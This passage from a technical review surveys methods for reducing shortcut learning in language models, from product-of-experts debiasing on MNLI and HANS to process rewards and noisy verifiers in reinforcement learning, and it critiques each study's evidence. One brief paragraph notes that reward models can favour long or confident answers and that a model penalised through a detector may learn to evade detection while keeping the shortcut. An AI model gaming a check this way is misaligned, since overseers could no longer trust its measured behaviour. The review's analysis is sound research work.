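Suppose two sentence pairs both have complete word overlap, but one is an entailment and the other is a contradiction. Because of the overlap, the bias-only model gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each for both pairs. The main model, early in training, gives entailment 40% and the others 30% each. For the entailment pair, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.36 / 0.39, or 92.3%.

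Training raises the correct label's logit in proportion to 1 minus the probability used in the loss. The last three rows of the table give this gradient.

| | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | entailment | contradiction |
| Bias-only model's probability for it | 90% | 5% |
| Main model's probability for it | 40% | 30% |
| Combined probability | 92.3% | 3.8% |
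| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, product of experts | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, reweighting | 0.06 | 0.67 |

In ordinary training the two pairs have about equal influence. With the product, the exception has 12.5 times as much influence as the other pair, because the bias-only model already classifies the other pair correctly.

The counts from MNLI show why this can remove the shortcut. Suppose the bias-only model has learned that overlap means entailment 89.2% of the time, and the main model still gives all three labels equal probability. Each of the 2,158 supporting pairs then raises the entailment logit by 0.108, and each of the 261 exceptions lowers it by 0.892. Both totals are about 233, so they cancel, and overlap alone does not push the main model towards entailment. In ordinary training, the totals would be about 1,439 upwards and 87 downwards.

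### Reweighting and confidence regularisation

Clark and colleagues used reweighting as a baseline. It multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. In the table, the weights are 0.10 and 0.95.

Reweighting needs some examples on which the bias-only model clearly fails. To show this, Clark and colleagues added a token to each MNLI hypothesis that nearly always ruled out one wrong label without identifying the right one. The bias-only model then assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting had little effect.

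Confidence regularisation, which Utama and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps every example but lowers the confidence that the main model should reach on easy ones. A first model, trained in the ordinary way, gives each label a probability qⱼ. The main model then learns to match the targets

tⱼ = qⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ qₖ^(1−b).

Suppose the first model gives the correct label 80% and the other two 15% and 5%. If b is 0.9, the targets are 38%, 32% and 29%, which is close to an even split. If b is 0.05, they are 78%, 16% and 6%, almost unchanged. The main model can therefore still learn from pairs that fit the shortcut, but training doesn't reward it for being confident about them.

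### When the product over-corrects

Multiplying the probabilities is justified only under an assumption. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, then

P(label | whole input) ∝ P(label | rest of input) × P(label | shortcut) / P(label).

The labels in MNLI are about equally common, so the last term has no effect. The bias-only model supplies the second factor, so the main model is left to learn the first.

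Clark and colleagues built a data set that breaks this assumption. In 80% of the training examples, a token at the start of the hypothesis matched the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the token was random. A second token, visible only to the main model, showed which case applied. When the first token was random, an unbiased model would give the label indicated by that token an average probability of 33%, but the main model gave it 22.5%. The main model had learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction in advance, and it still did so when used alone.

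Their remedy, the learned mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the shortcut:

p̂ⱼ ∝ pⱼ · bⱼ^g(x),

where g(x) is a positive number computed from the input. On the same data, g was close to 0 where the first token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere, and the 22.5% rose to 34.5%. However, the main model can also set g to 0 everywhere and absorb the shortcut itself, which sometimes happened. A further penalty discourages this, but Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data and chose its strength on the test set. Scores for that version are therefore optimistic.

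### Scores on HANS

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared the older methods on the same BERT model, with five runs each. Its product of experts follows a 2020 version by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Just Train Twice, also compared, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The stress tests cover several weaknesses of MNLI models, not only word overlap.

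| Training method | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% |

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so these gains are easy to misread. If the models still correctly answered every pair that fits the shortcut, their accuracy on the misleading half would be about 25% with ordinary training, 39% with the product and 44% with confidence regularisation. Even the best model would then fail on most of the pairs HANS was designed to test.

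None of the three methods improved BERT's scores on the stress tests. They made BERT less dependent on word overlap, but the scores are not evidence that it learned a more general method of inference. The small losses on MNLI are less surprising, because overlap is useful evidence about ordinary sentence pairs.

### Shortcuts that remain readable inside the model

A model can stop relying on a shortcut and still represent it. Korakakis and colleagues cite Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) for the finding that methods of this kind can even strengthen shortcut features inside the model. They ran a similar test themselves, using probes to measure how much a model's activations compress the information about whether a pair contains a shortcut. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to read from the activations.

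| Training method | Word overlap | Unbroken run of words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Interpolated learning | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The methods that did better on HANS than ordinary training therefore often made the shortcut easier to read. (The paper prints identical values for the product of experts and Just Train Twice in all three columns, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

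The over-correction that Clark and colleagues found suggests one reason. To cancel the bias-only model's prediction, the main model has to compute what it will be, and a probe can find this information. Both methods also require the main model to distinguish pairs that fit the shortcut from those that do not.

Readability alone does not show that a model uses the shortcut to answer. Word overlap is also useful for correct inference, since a model has to match words before it can compare who did what to whom. But the result is evidence against the idea that these penalties remove the shortcut circuit. The model may only have changed how its last layers use the information, and further fine-tuning might restore the old behaviour.

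### Held-out predictions as the bias-only model

Clark and colleagues' methods require someone to identify the shortcut first. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proposes memorisation-aware training (MAT), which uses held-out predictions to find the shortcut.

Bayat and colleagues start from the idea that memorisation can let a model keep relying on a shortcut. Suppose 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the background gets the remaining 10% wrong, and these errors should push it to use the animal's shape. But if each picture has distinctive details, the classifier can memorise the exceptions instead. The training loss then falls to almost zero while the classifier still relies on the background for the other pictures. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which learns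 the true feature when there are no such details but follows the background on new examples when there are enough of them.

An example that a network has memorised gives itself away when it is left out of training, because the network then falls back on the shortcut. MAT uses this in four steps:

1. Split the training data at random and train one network on each half, in a way that exaggerates their reliance on easy cues.
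2. Record each network's predictions for the half it did not see.
3. Calibrate them. If 70% of the examples for which the networks predict "contradiction" really have that label, a confident prediction of "contradiction" becomes 70%.
4. Train a new model with the calibrated probabilities hⱼ in the loss:

p̂ⱼ = pⱼhⱼ / Σₖ pₖhₖ.

This is the product of experts with h in place of b. For an exception, h is low on the correct label, so the loss stays high until the main model assigns that label a high probability.

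Bayat and colleagues tested MAT with BERT on MNLI, where the shortcut was the link between negation words and contradiction. They divided the test pairs into six groups, by label and by whether negation was present, and reported the accuracy of the worst group. Without group labels, MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 73.0%, while average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.6%. When group labels for the validation set were used to help choose the settings and the stopping point, worst-group accuracy reached 74.6%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, MAT without group labels reached 68.1% in the worst group, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training and 72.2% for an earlier method that also uses held-out predictions.

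The main model could still memorise the exceptions under the new loss. Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the logits changes the solution that training finally reaches, whereas reweighting changes only how training gets there. But the shift in their demonstration grows with the size of the weights, while the shift in MAT is fixed. A fixed shift matters less as the logits grow, so the demonstration does not show whether MAT would still work under very long training. They stopped training in their experiments when the worst group's validation accuracy no longer improved.

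### Mislabelled examples look like exceptions

Suppose someone labels a real entailment with full word overlap as a contradiction. The bias-only model assigns the wrong label a probability of 5%, as it does for a true exception to the shortcut, and the product of experts gives the mislabelled example a gradient of 0.96. Reweighting and Just Train Twice also give it extra weight. These methods emphasise label errors, whereas weight decay removed random ones in modular addition because storing each one required larger weights.

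Even a low rate of labelling errors matters, because the shortcut is usually right. If 5% of the 2,158 supporting pairs in MNLI were mislabelled, they would add 108 false exceptions to the 261 real ones. About 29% of the examples with the largest weights would then have wrong labels.

MAT has the same difficulty. The two networks would tend to predict the true label of a mislabelled example, so h would be low for the recorded label and the loss would rise. Bayat and colleagues did not test MAT on wrong labels, and they leave distinguishing harmful from harmless memorisation to future work.

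They did study the distinction in a small regression task with noisy targets, using ordinary training. Each input had one meaningful feature and many random ones. When the random features were faint, the model learned the true curve and used them only to store the leftover errors, which did no harm on new inputs. When the random features were ten times stronger, the model relied on them and only partly learned the curve. Without any random features, it had to bend the curve to pass through the noisy points and predicted badly. Memorising an error can therefore be better than distorting the general solution to fit it, but a penalty on all memorisation discourages the harmless kind along with the harmful kind.

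Korakakis and colleagues added 5% label noise to MNLI and report much larger damage than the other evidence suggests. Ordinary training fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, while Just Train Twice reached 36.9% and interpolated learning 64.8%. This ranking fits the argument that giving errors extra weight does harm. But the size of the drop for ordinary training is unexplained, and on CivilComments, which has only two labels, ordinary training scored 44.3%, worse than random guessing. The set-up may be faulty, so the experiment is weak evidence for any of the methods.

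### Penalties that suppress valid features

General penalties on the weights don't need a bias-only model, but they cannot distinguish a shortcut from a valid feature that accompanies it. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analysed this problem for a linear layer on top of extracted features.

In the simplest case, the answer equals a valid feature u, and a shortcut s is identical to u throughout training. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. L1 gives all non-negative splits the same penalty, so it may put the whole weight on s. The L2 penalty is smallest when each weight is 0.5, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting all the weight on one feature gives 1. When s becomes random on new data, half of the L2 prediction is noise, and u has half the influence it should have.

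In synthetic tests with a linear model, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with features that the researchers already knew to be valid. L1 and L2 exempted these features from the penalty, but failed when the shortcut was correlated with valid features that were not exempt. A third method penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the answer, and succeeded in all three synthetic settings. However, Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and the other effects to 1, which made the penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times stronger. Using this method requires knowing in advance which feature is the shortcut, or estimating it well.

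They also tested the penalties on MNLI, using features from BERT. Negation words appeared in contradictions during training but in entailments during testing. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut features but also made predictions worse, probably because the shortcut was mixed with useful information about meaning. They did not test bias-only models, which direct the penalty at one way of answering. The over-correction in Clark and colleagues' experiment shows that using these models can also penalise more than the shortcut.

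### Newer methods and larger models

Interpolated learning, the method that Korakakis and colleagues propose, mixes examples instead of reweighting them. A small model first classifies the training data, and its mistakes serve as the exceptions. When the main model processes an ordinary example i, training replaces its final activations z(i) with

(1 − m) · z(i) + m · z(j),

where j is a random exception with the same label and m is a random number between 0 and 0.5. An entailment with high word overlap thus takes on some features of an entailment with low overlap. The shortcut becomes a less reliable cue, while whatever the two examples share remains.

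With BERT, this method scored 84.6% on MNLI, 75.6% on HANS and 66.5% on the stress tests. The HANS and stress-test scores were the best in the comparison. Mixing with exceptions that had a different label worked less well. The method does not depend much on the small model, since the HANS score was still 75.3% when the main model used its own early mistakes instead.

The gains persisted in larger models. The table gives scores on HANS.

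| Model | Weights | Ordinary training | Interpolated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 750 million | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9% | 84.5% |

T5-3B did better with ordinary training than the smaller BERT did with any of the penalties, so a better pretrained model can help as much as a special training method. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier.

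Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tested two more recent models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which have about a billion weights each. One probe finds the direction in a model's activations that best predicts the label, and another finds the direction that best predicts the shortcut. If w and v are these two directions, their entanglement is

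|w · v| / (‖w‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The penalty discourages the activations from varying together along the two directions.

Singh trained the models on MNLI data in which word overlap predicted the label 99% of the time, then tested them on data where overlap did not predict the label. The second task was sentiment classification with an artificial shortcut, either capital letters or a speaker's name in front of the text.

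| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary | With penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker's name | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker's name | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |

Singh says the penalty did not help with the speaker's name because that shortcut was easy to read but not entangled with the label. If that is right, the speaker's name is a clear example of a readable shortcut that does little harm.

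These results need independent confirmation. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a remarkable coincidence across two models and three shortcuts. The main results use a single random seed, and the graphs meant to show other seeds are labelled "illustrative". During training, Llama's entanglement was in the same range, about 0.09 to 0.15, for word overlap and for the speaker's name, although the penalty supposedly helped with only one of them. The probes rely on a balanced pool of examples, and Singh did not test whether adding such examples to ordinary training would have worked as well.

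Just Train Twice did poorly for a simpler reason. After its first round of training on the capital-letter data, Llama made only 7 errors among 10,000 examples, so the second round had almost nothing to emphasise. The more easily a model fits exceptions to the shortcut, the less its training errors reveal about the shortcut, and the more these methods need a deliberately weak model or held-out predictions.

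Shortcuts can also involve topics instead of particular words. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop sentiment classifiers from treating any mention of food as positive. One added network removes topic information from the activations, and a second checks that the original activations can still be reconstructed, so that the rest of the content is preserved. The paper reports that F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose by 10 points on film reviews but only 2 on business reviews. The method needs no human annotation of topics because GPT-4o labels them first.

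## Reasoning in large language models: penalties on gradients and rewards

Building a bias-only model requires a description of the shortcut or a weak model that relies on it. Both are harder to get for reasoning problems, where a model might recall an answer, follow a familiar template or combine heuristics, as large models do in arithmetic. Some newer methods use the gradients of training examples to detect signs of a shortcut. Others reward the steps of a solution as well as its answer.

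### Scoring examples by their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose shortcut-aware reasoning training (SART), which compares each training example with a small validation set. If g is the gradient for the example and v is the average gradient for the validation set, their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

A = (g · v) / (‖g‖ ‖v‖).

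A low value means that learning from the example does little for the validation set, or harms it. A second number, R, is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer tokens and not from the reasoning before them. With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the two combine into a score,

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and the example's loss counts with a weight of e^(−3S).

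SART also changes the gradient itself. If A is below 0.3, it removes the part of g that lies along v. If R is above 0.5, it halves the part that comes from the answer tokens.

Suppose a model has only two weights, v is (1, 0), and R is below 0.5 for two training examples.

| | Opposing example | Helpful example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | (−3, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Alignment A | −0.60 | 0.24 |
| Score S | 0.90 | 0.06 |
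| Weight | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Gradient after removal | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Training on the opposing example would raise the validation loss, and removing the −3 prevents this. Training on the helpful example would lower the loss slightly, but SART prevents this too by removing the 1. Cao and colleagues say the removed part does not transfer, although they define v as the direction that improves general reasoning. Removing this part only when A is negative would avoid the problem.

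The method also depends on a validation set without the shortcut. If the validation examples contained it, v might be (−1, 0). The opposing example would then have an alignment of 0.60 and keep its full weight, while the helpful example's weight would fall to 0.20. SART would suppress the exceptions to the shortcut, which are the examples a model most needs in order to unlearn it.

### What the SART experiments measured

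Cao and colleagues present SART as a method for large language models, but they tested it on a transformer with 3.2 million weights and three synthetic yes-or-no tasks. In one task, the true rule is whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is whether a is at least 5. For 7 + 1, the shortcut wrongly gives yes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 70% followed the shortcut and 30% the true rule. The 500 validation examples and the test set followed only the true rule.

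The table gives averages over the three tasks for some of the methods. Robustness is accuracy on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Data filtering drops examples on which the model is already very confident, and influence filtering drops those estimated to be harmful.

| Method | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9% | 19.0% |
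| Data filtering | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Influence filtering | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

Cao and colleagues claim that SART improves accuracy by 16.5 points and robustness by 40.2 points over the strongest of eleven baselines. Both figures use influence filtering as the baseline. Data filtering was more robust than influence filtering, and SART's robustness gain over it is 33.3 points.

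Other results make the size of the gain uncertain. Cao and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy and 87.9% robustness in their main results, but 87.6% and 74.2% for the same settings in their search over 80 settings. Reweighting alone reached 40.1% robustness, and changing the gradient alone reached 40.5%. Adding their separate gains to the result of ordinary training would give only about 61%, so the other 27 points in the main result depend on an unexplained interaction between the two methods.

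The comparison also lacks a model trained on the validation examples. SART used 500 of these, which followed the true rule, while the training set contained only about 600 such examples. Adding the validation examples to ordinary training would show how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the extra clean data.

### Replacing names and trimming the weight change

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove a possible shortcut from the text instead of penalising it. The commercial model GPT-4o-mini finds the events in each question and replaces them with random capital letters, so "every cat is a mammal" might become "every K is a Q". Gui and Ji then fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on the altered questions and test it on questions altered in the same way.

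The method was tested on PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions. In the "anti-sense" version, the statements contradict common knowledge, and in the "nonsense" version, invented words replace the names. The models in the table answered only yes or no.

| Training | Common sense | Anti-sense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, 100 examples | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| Letters, 100 examples | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
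| Original text, 90% of the data | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| Letters, 90% of the data | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

More data of the original kind did not help with the anti-sense questions, but replacing the names helped a great deal. Gui and Ji say that the method lowers scores on common-sense questions by at most about 3%, but with 100 examples they fell by almost 11 points. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, the method helped with 100 examples but made little difference with 90% of the data.

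The replacement works because the names are irrelevant to the logic, as Gui and Ji knew in advance. It also makes unfamiliar test questions look like the training questions before they reach the fine-tuned model. The scores therefore show that the two models together can handle unfamiliar names, but not that the fine-tuned model has learned to ignore them.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, intervene after fine-tuning. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple terms,

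ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the largest strength σ to the smallest. Each term responds to one input pattern v with one output pattern u. If the strengths are 5, 2, 0.3 and 0.1, keeping half of the terms means keeping those with strengths 5 and 2. Sun and Troitskii add only the largest terms back to the original weights.

Sun and Troitskii tried this on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and four classification tasks, including MNLI and CivilComments. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that do not. Keeping 5 to 20% of the terms reduced this gap by 23 to 68% across the twelve combinations of model and task, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They claim a reduction of up to five times in the abstract, but 68% is about three times. Computing the terms requires no labels for the shortcut, but they chose the share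 to keep using results on data with such labels, so the reported gains depend on them.

The method stopped being selective in a further test, in which Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in a training set. The fine-tuned model learned little besides the marker. Dropping terms raised accuracy from about 51% to 87%, but only by returning the model to its state before fine-tuning. A shortcut can therefore occupy the largest terms, and this seems most likely when the shortcut is very easy to learn. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that part of the improvement on the other tasks may also come from moving back towards the original model, and they did not inspect the terms directly.

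### What a reward for the final answer leaves open

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems and a program checks the final answers. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the prompt tells the model to add before it multiplies, and the problem is 5 + 3 × 1. One solution follows the instruction and gets 8 × 1 = 8. Another multiplies first and gets 5 + 3 = 8. Two more solutions are wrong. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average is 0.5. Both right answers score 0.5 above it, so training strengthens both methods equally. The two methods earn different rewards only on problems where their answers differ, such as 2 + 3 × 4, which gives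 20 under the prompt's rule and 14 under the usual one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, build a theory on this point and call the result "Reward-Induced Manifold Collapse". They assume that, on the training problems, the features needed for real reasoning provide no information about the reward beyond what a shortcut feature provides, and that the shortcut takes far fewer examples to learn. A model that represents only the shortcut can then earn the full reward, and training favours such a model because the shortcut is easier to learn.

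The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume the preference for the easier solution rather than deriving it from how training works. The first assumption would also be false if the training set contained enough problems like 2 + 3 × 4.

Their second result is a lower bound on the loss of a model that follows the shortcut. If the shortcut works for a share η of the kinds of problem in a test, and the model's loss is at least δ on the rest, its average loss is at least (1 − η)δ. For example, the bound is 0.1 when η = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Adding more problems of the same kinds does not lower the bound, because it does not change η.

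### Rewards for each step

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a process reward, which scores every step of a solution. In 5 + 3 × 1, a model that starts with 3 × 1 = 3 breaks the new rule and loses reward at that step, even though its final answer is right. The two methods now earn different rewards on every problem where their steps differ.

The comparison of outcome and process rewards used 472 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and versions of those problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten with changed rules. The table gives averages over five runs.

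| Model | Reward | Standard rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The process reward barely affected accuracy under the standard rules but raised it by 15 to 30 points under the changed rules. Models trained with outcome rewards often restated the new rule correctly but then used the old one.

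The cause of the difference is uncertain, because the paper hardly describes the training problems or the model that scored the steps. If training with the process reward included problems with changed rules, the test was not out-of-distribution for the models trained that way. The comparison also omits the models' accuracy before reinforcement learning. The models knew the usual order of operations from pretraining, so outcome rewards may have preserved that habit instead of creating a shortcut.

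Chen and colleagues also used probes to look for reasoning inside two of the models, on problems where a symbol such as "+" stood for a different operation. With outcome rewards, the probes could identify the symbol from the first layer onwards but did little better than chance at identifying the operation it stood for. With process rewards, the operation became readable in layers 16 to 24. These results come from one run per model. It is also hard to see how a model could solve 43.6% of the problems with changed rules without ever representing a changed rule, although the probes used different problems.

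Process rewards need a reliable judge of each step. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) identifies a weakness of outcome rewards, but learned judges have weaknesses too. According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models can favour long answers, certain formats or a confident tone, and training can amplify these preferences. More generally, when a penalty relies on a detector, a model may learn to avoid detection while keeping the shortcut.

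### Longer reasoning during training

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outcome reward and gives the model more room to reason during training. The paper describes two ways this could weaken shortcuts.

Training can rule out some shortcuts without a penalty by restricting how the model computes its answers. Suppose the task is to move round a cycle of three states, 0 → 1 → 2 → 0, and training shows only the moves from 0 and 1. A model that answers in one step can fit both moves and still send 2 to any state. If the model must instead produce each answer by applying one rule on the three states four times, the only rule that fits both moves also sends 2 to 0.

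- It cannot send 2 to 1, because four applications would have to swap 1 and 2, and a rule that swaps them returns each to its starting point after four.
- It cannot send 2 to itself. After four applications on three states, every result must lie on a loop, but 0 would go to 1, and 1 would not be on one.

Only the correct move from 2 to 0 remains. Xue and colleagues prove a general version of this for larger cycles and suitable numbers of repetitions.

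The other way uses a penalty. In their simplified model, the prediction is the sum of a general channel and a shortcut channel. The general channel multiplies an input by w at each of k steps, where w is at most 1.1. The shortcut channel stores a separate answer for each training input and gives 0 for any new one. In their example, the inputs are all +1 or −1, the correct answer is twice one of them, and there are 128 possible training inputs. The penalty is λ times the sum of w² and the squares of all stored answers, with λ = 0.00001.

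Storing every answer adds 128 × 2² = 512 to this sum. With eight steps, the general channel needs only w = 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09, which adds about 1.2. With fewer than eight steps, it cannot reach a factor of 2, so the shortcut channel has to supply the rest.

| Steps k | Largest possible factor, 1.1ᵏ | Smallest possible squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
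| 7 | 1.95 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 0 |

The training error stays below 0.006 at every k, so it does not reflect the improvement on new inputs. As in the circuit-efficiency theory for modular addition, the penalty favours the general solution because that solution's size does not grow with the number of examples. Xue and colleagues caution that some natural shortcuts may receive little penalty, and longer reasoning might not help against those.

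They found similar patterns in practice. On a synthetic search task, a small transformer that applied the same layers repeatedly reached nearly 100% accuracy on familiar examples with about 2 repetitions. Its accuracy on a different kind of example kept improving up to about 44 repetitions. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on polynomial equations with limits of 128 to 4,096 tokens per solution. Accuracy on new equations peaked at a limit of 256, but accuracy on mixed arithmetic, which was not in the training data, rose with every increase. The pattern remained when all the models could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test.

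With limits of 128 and 256, the solutions suddenly became shorter during training, and the models eventually answered with little written reasoning. This fits a shortcut, though the models may also have lost the habit of writing out steps that mixed arithmetic requires. Xue and colleagues measured accuracy and solution length, not the computation inside the model. They suggest that standard parts of reinforcement learning, such as limits on how far each update can move the model, act as the penalty, but did not test this by varying them.

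### Errors in the reward

An automatic checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise its quality as

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In their theory, any positive J leads the model towards right answers, and errors mainly slow it down. At J = 0 the model tends towards neither right nor wrong answers, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the change occurred at J = 0, as predicted. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports compatible results for several types of error and model families.

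This is reassuring about right and wrong answers, but it provides little evidence of how a model reaches a right one. Even a perfect checker accepts correct answers whether the model recalled or derived them, so J does not measure how strongly training pushes the model to reason.

Experiments with uninformative rewards provide clearer evidence about memorisation. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random, depended only on format or were given for wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version and attributed much of the improvement to test answers it had memorised in pretraining. The largest gains came on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, whose problems had probably appeared in the model's pretraining data.

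As training with wrong rewards continued, the Qwen model gave the correct MATH-500 answers a higher probability but became worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which showed no sign of having memorised the test, became worse at predicting both the answers and the full text. On LiveMathBench, a test without known leaks, the Qwen model improved only slightly. It improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that it learned to format its answers better or to use skills it already had.

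Uninformative rewards can therefore favour memorised answers in a model that already has them. The evidence does not cover models without memorised answers, or ordinary checker errors, which still leave J positive.

### Tracing memorised answers through the layers

Yan and colleagues also examined how the model retrieves these answers. They copied activations from the trained model into the original one and found that feed-forward neurons accounted for more of the improvement than attention did. They then restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. On questions they had classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Accuracy hardly changed on other questions and stayed at 70% on their LiveMathBench sample.

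The selective damage suggests that training changed these layers in a way that helps the model retrieve stored answers. Other layers are also involved, because keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 did not reproduce the improvement. The classification of questions is also uncertain, because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could include problems it had learned to solve. They also report that the original model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, which is hard to reconcile with that definition.

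In a further experiment, they weakened selected neurons in layer 19 only when a probe classed a prompt as likely to trigger a memorised answer. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, and accuracy on the 128 fell from 100% to 85%. Because accuracy started at 100%, any disturbance could only lower it. On four newer benchmarks, the probe flagged just 3 of 330 questions, so the neurons were rarely weakened and the nearly unchanged scores do not show that they are unnecessary for reasoning.

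Of these studies, the one by Yan and colleagues examines a learned computation in the most detail. They located part of a route to memorised answers. Chen and colleagues used probes but did not test whether the model relied on what they found, and the evidence for the other methods is mainly accuracy results. No study here has identified a circuit for general reasoning that a penalty or a better reward produced.
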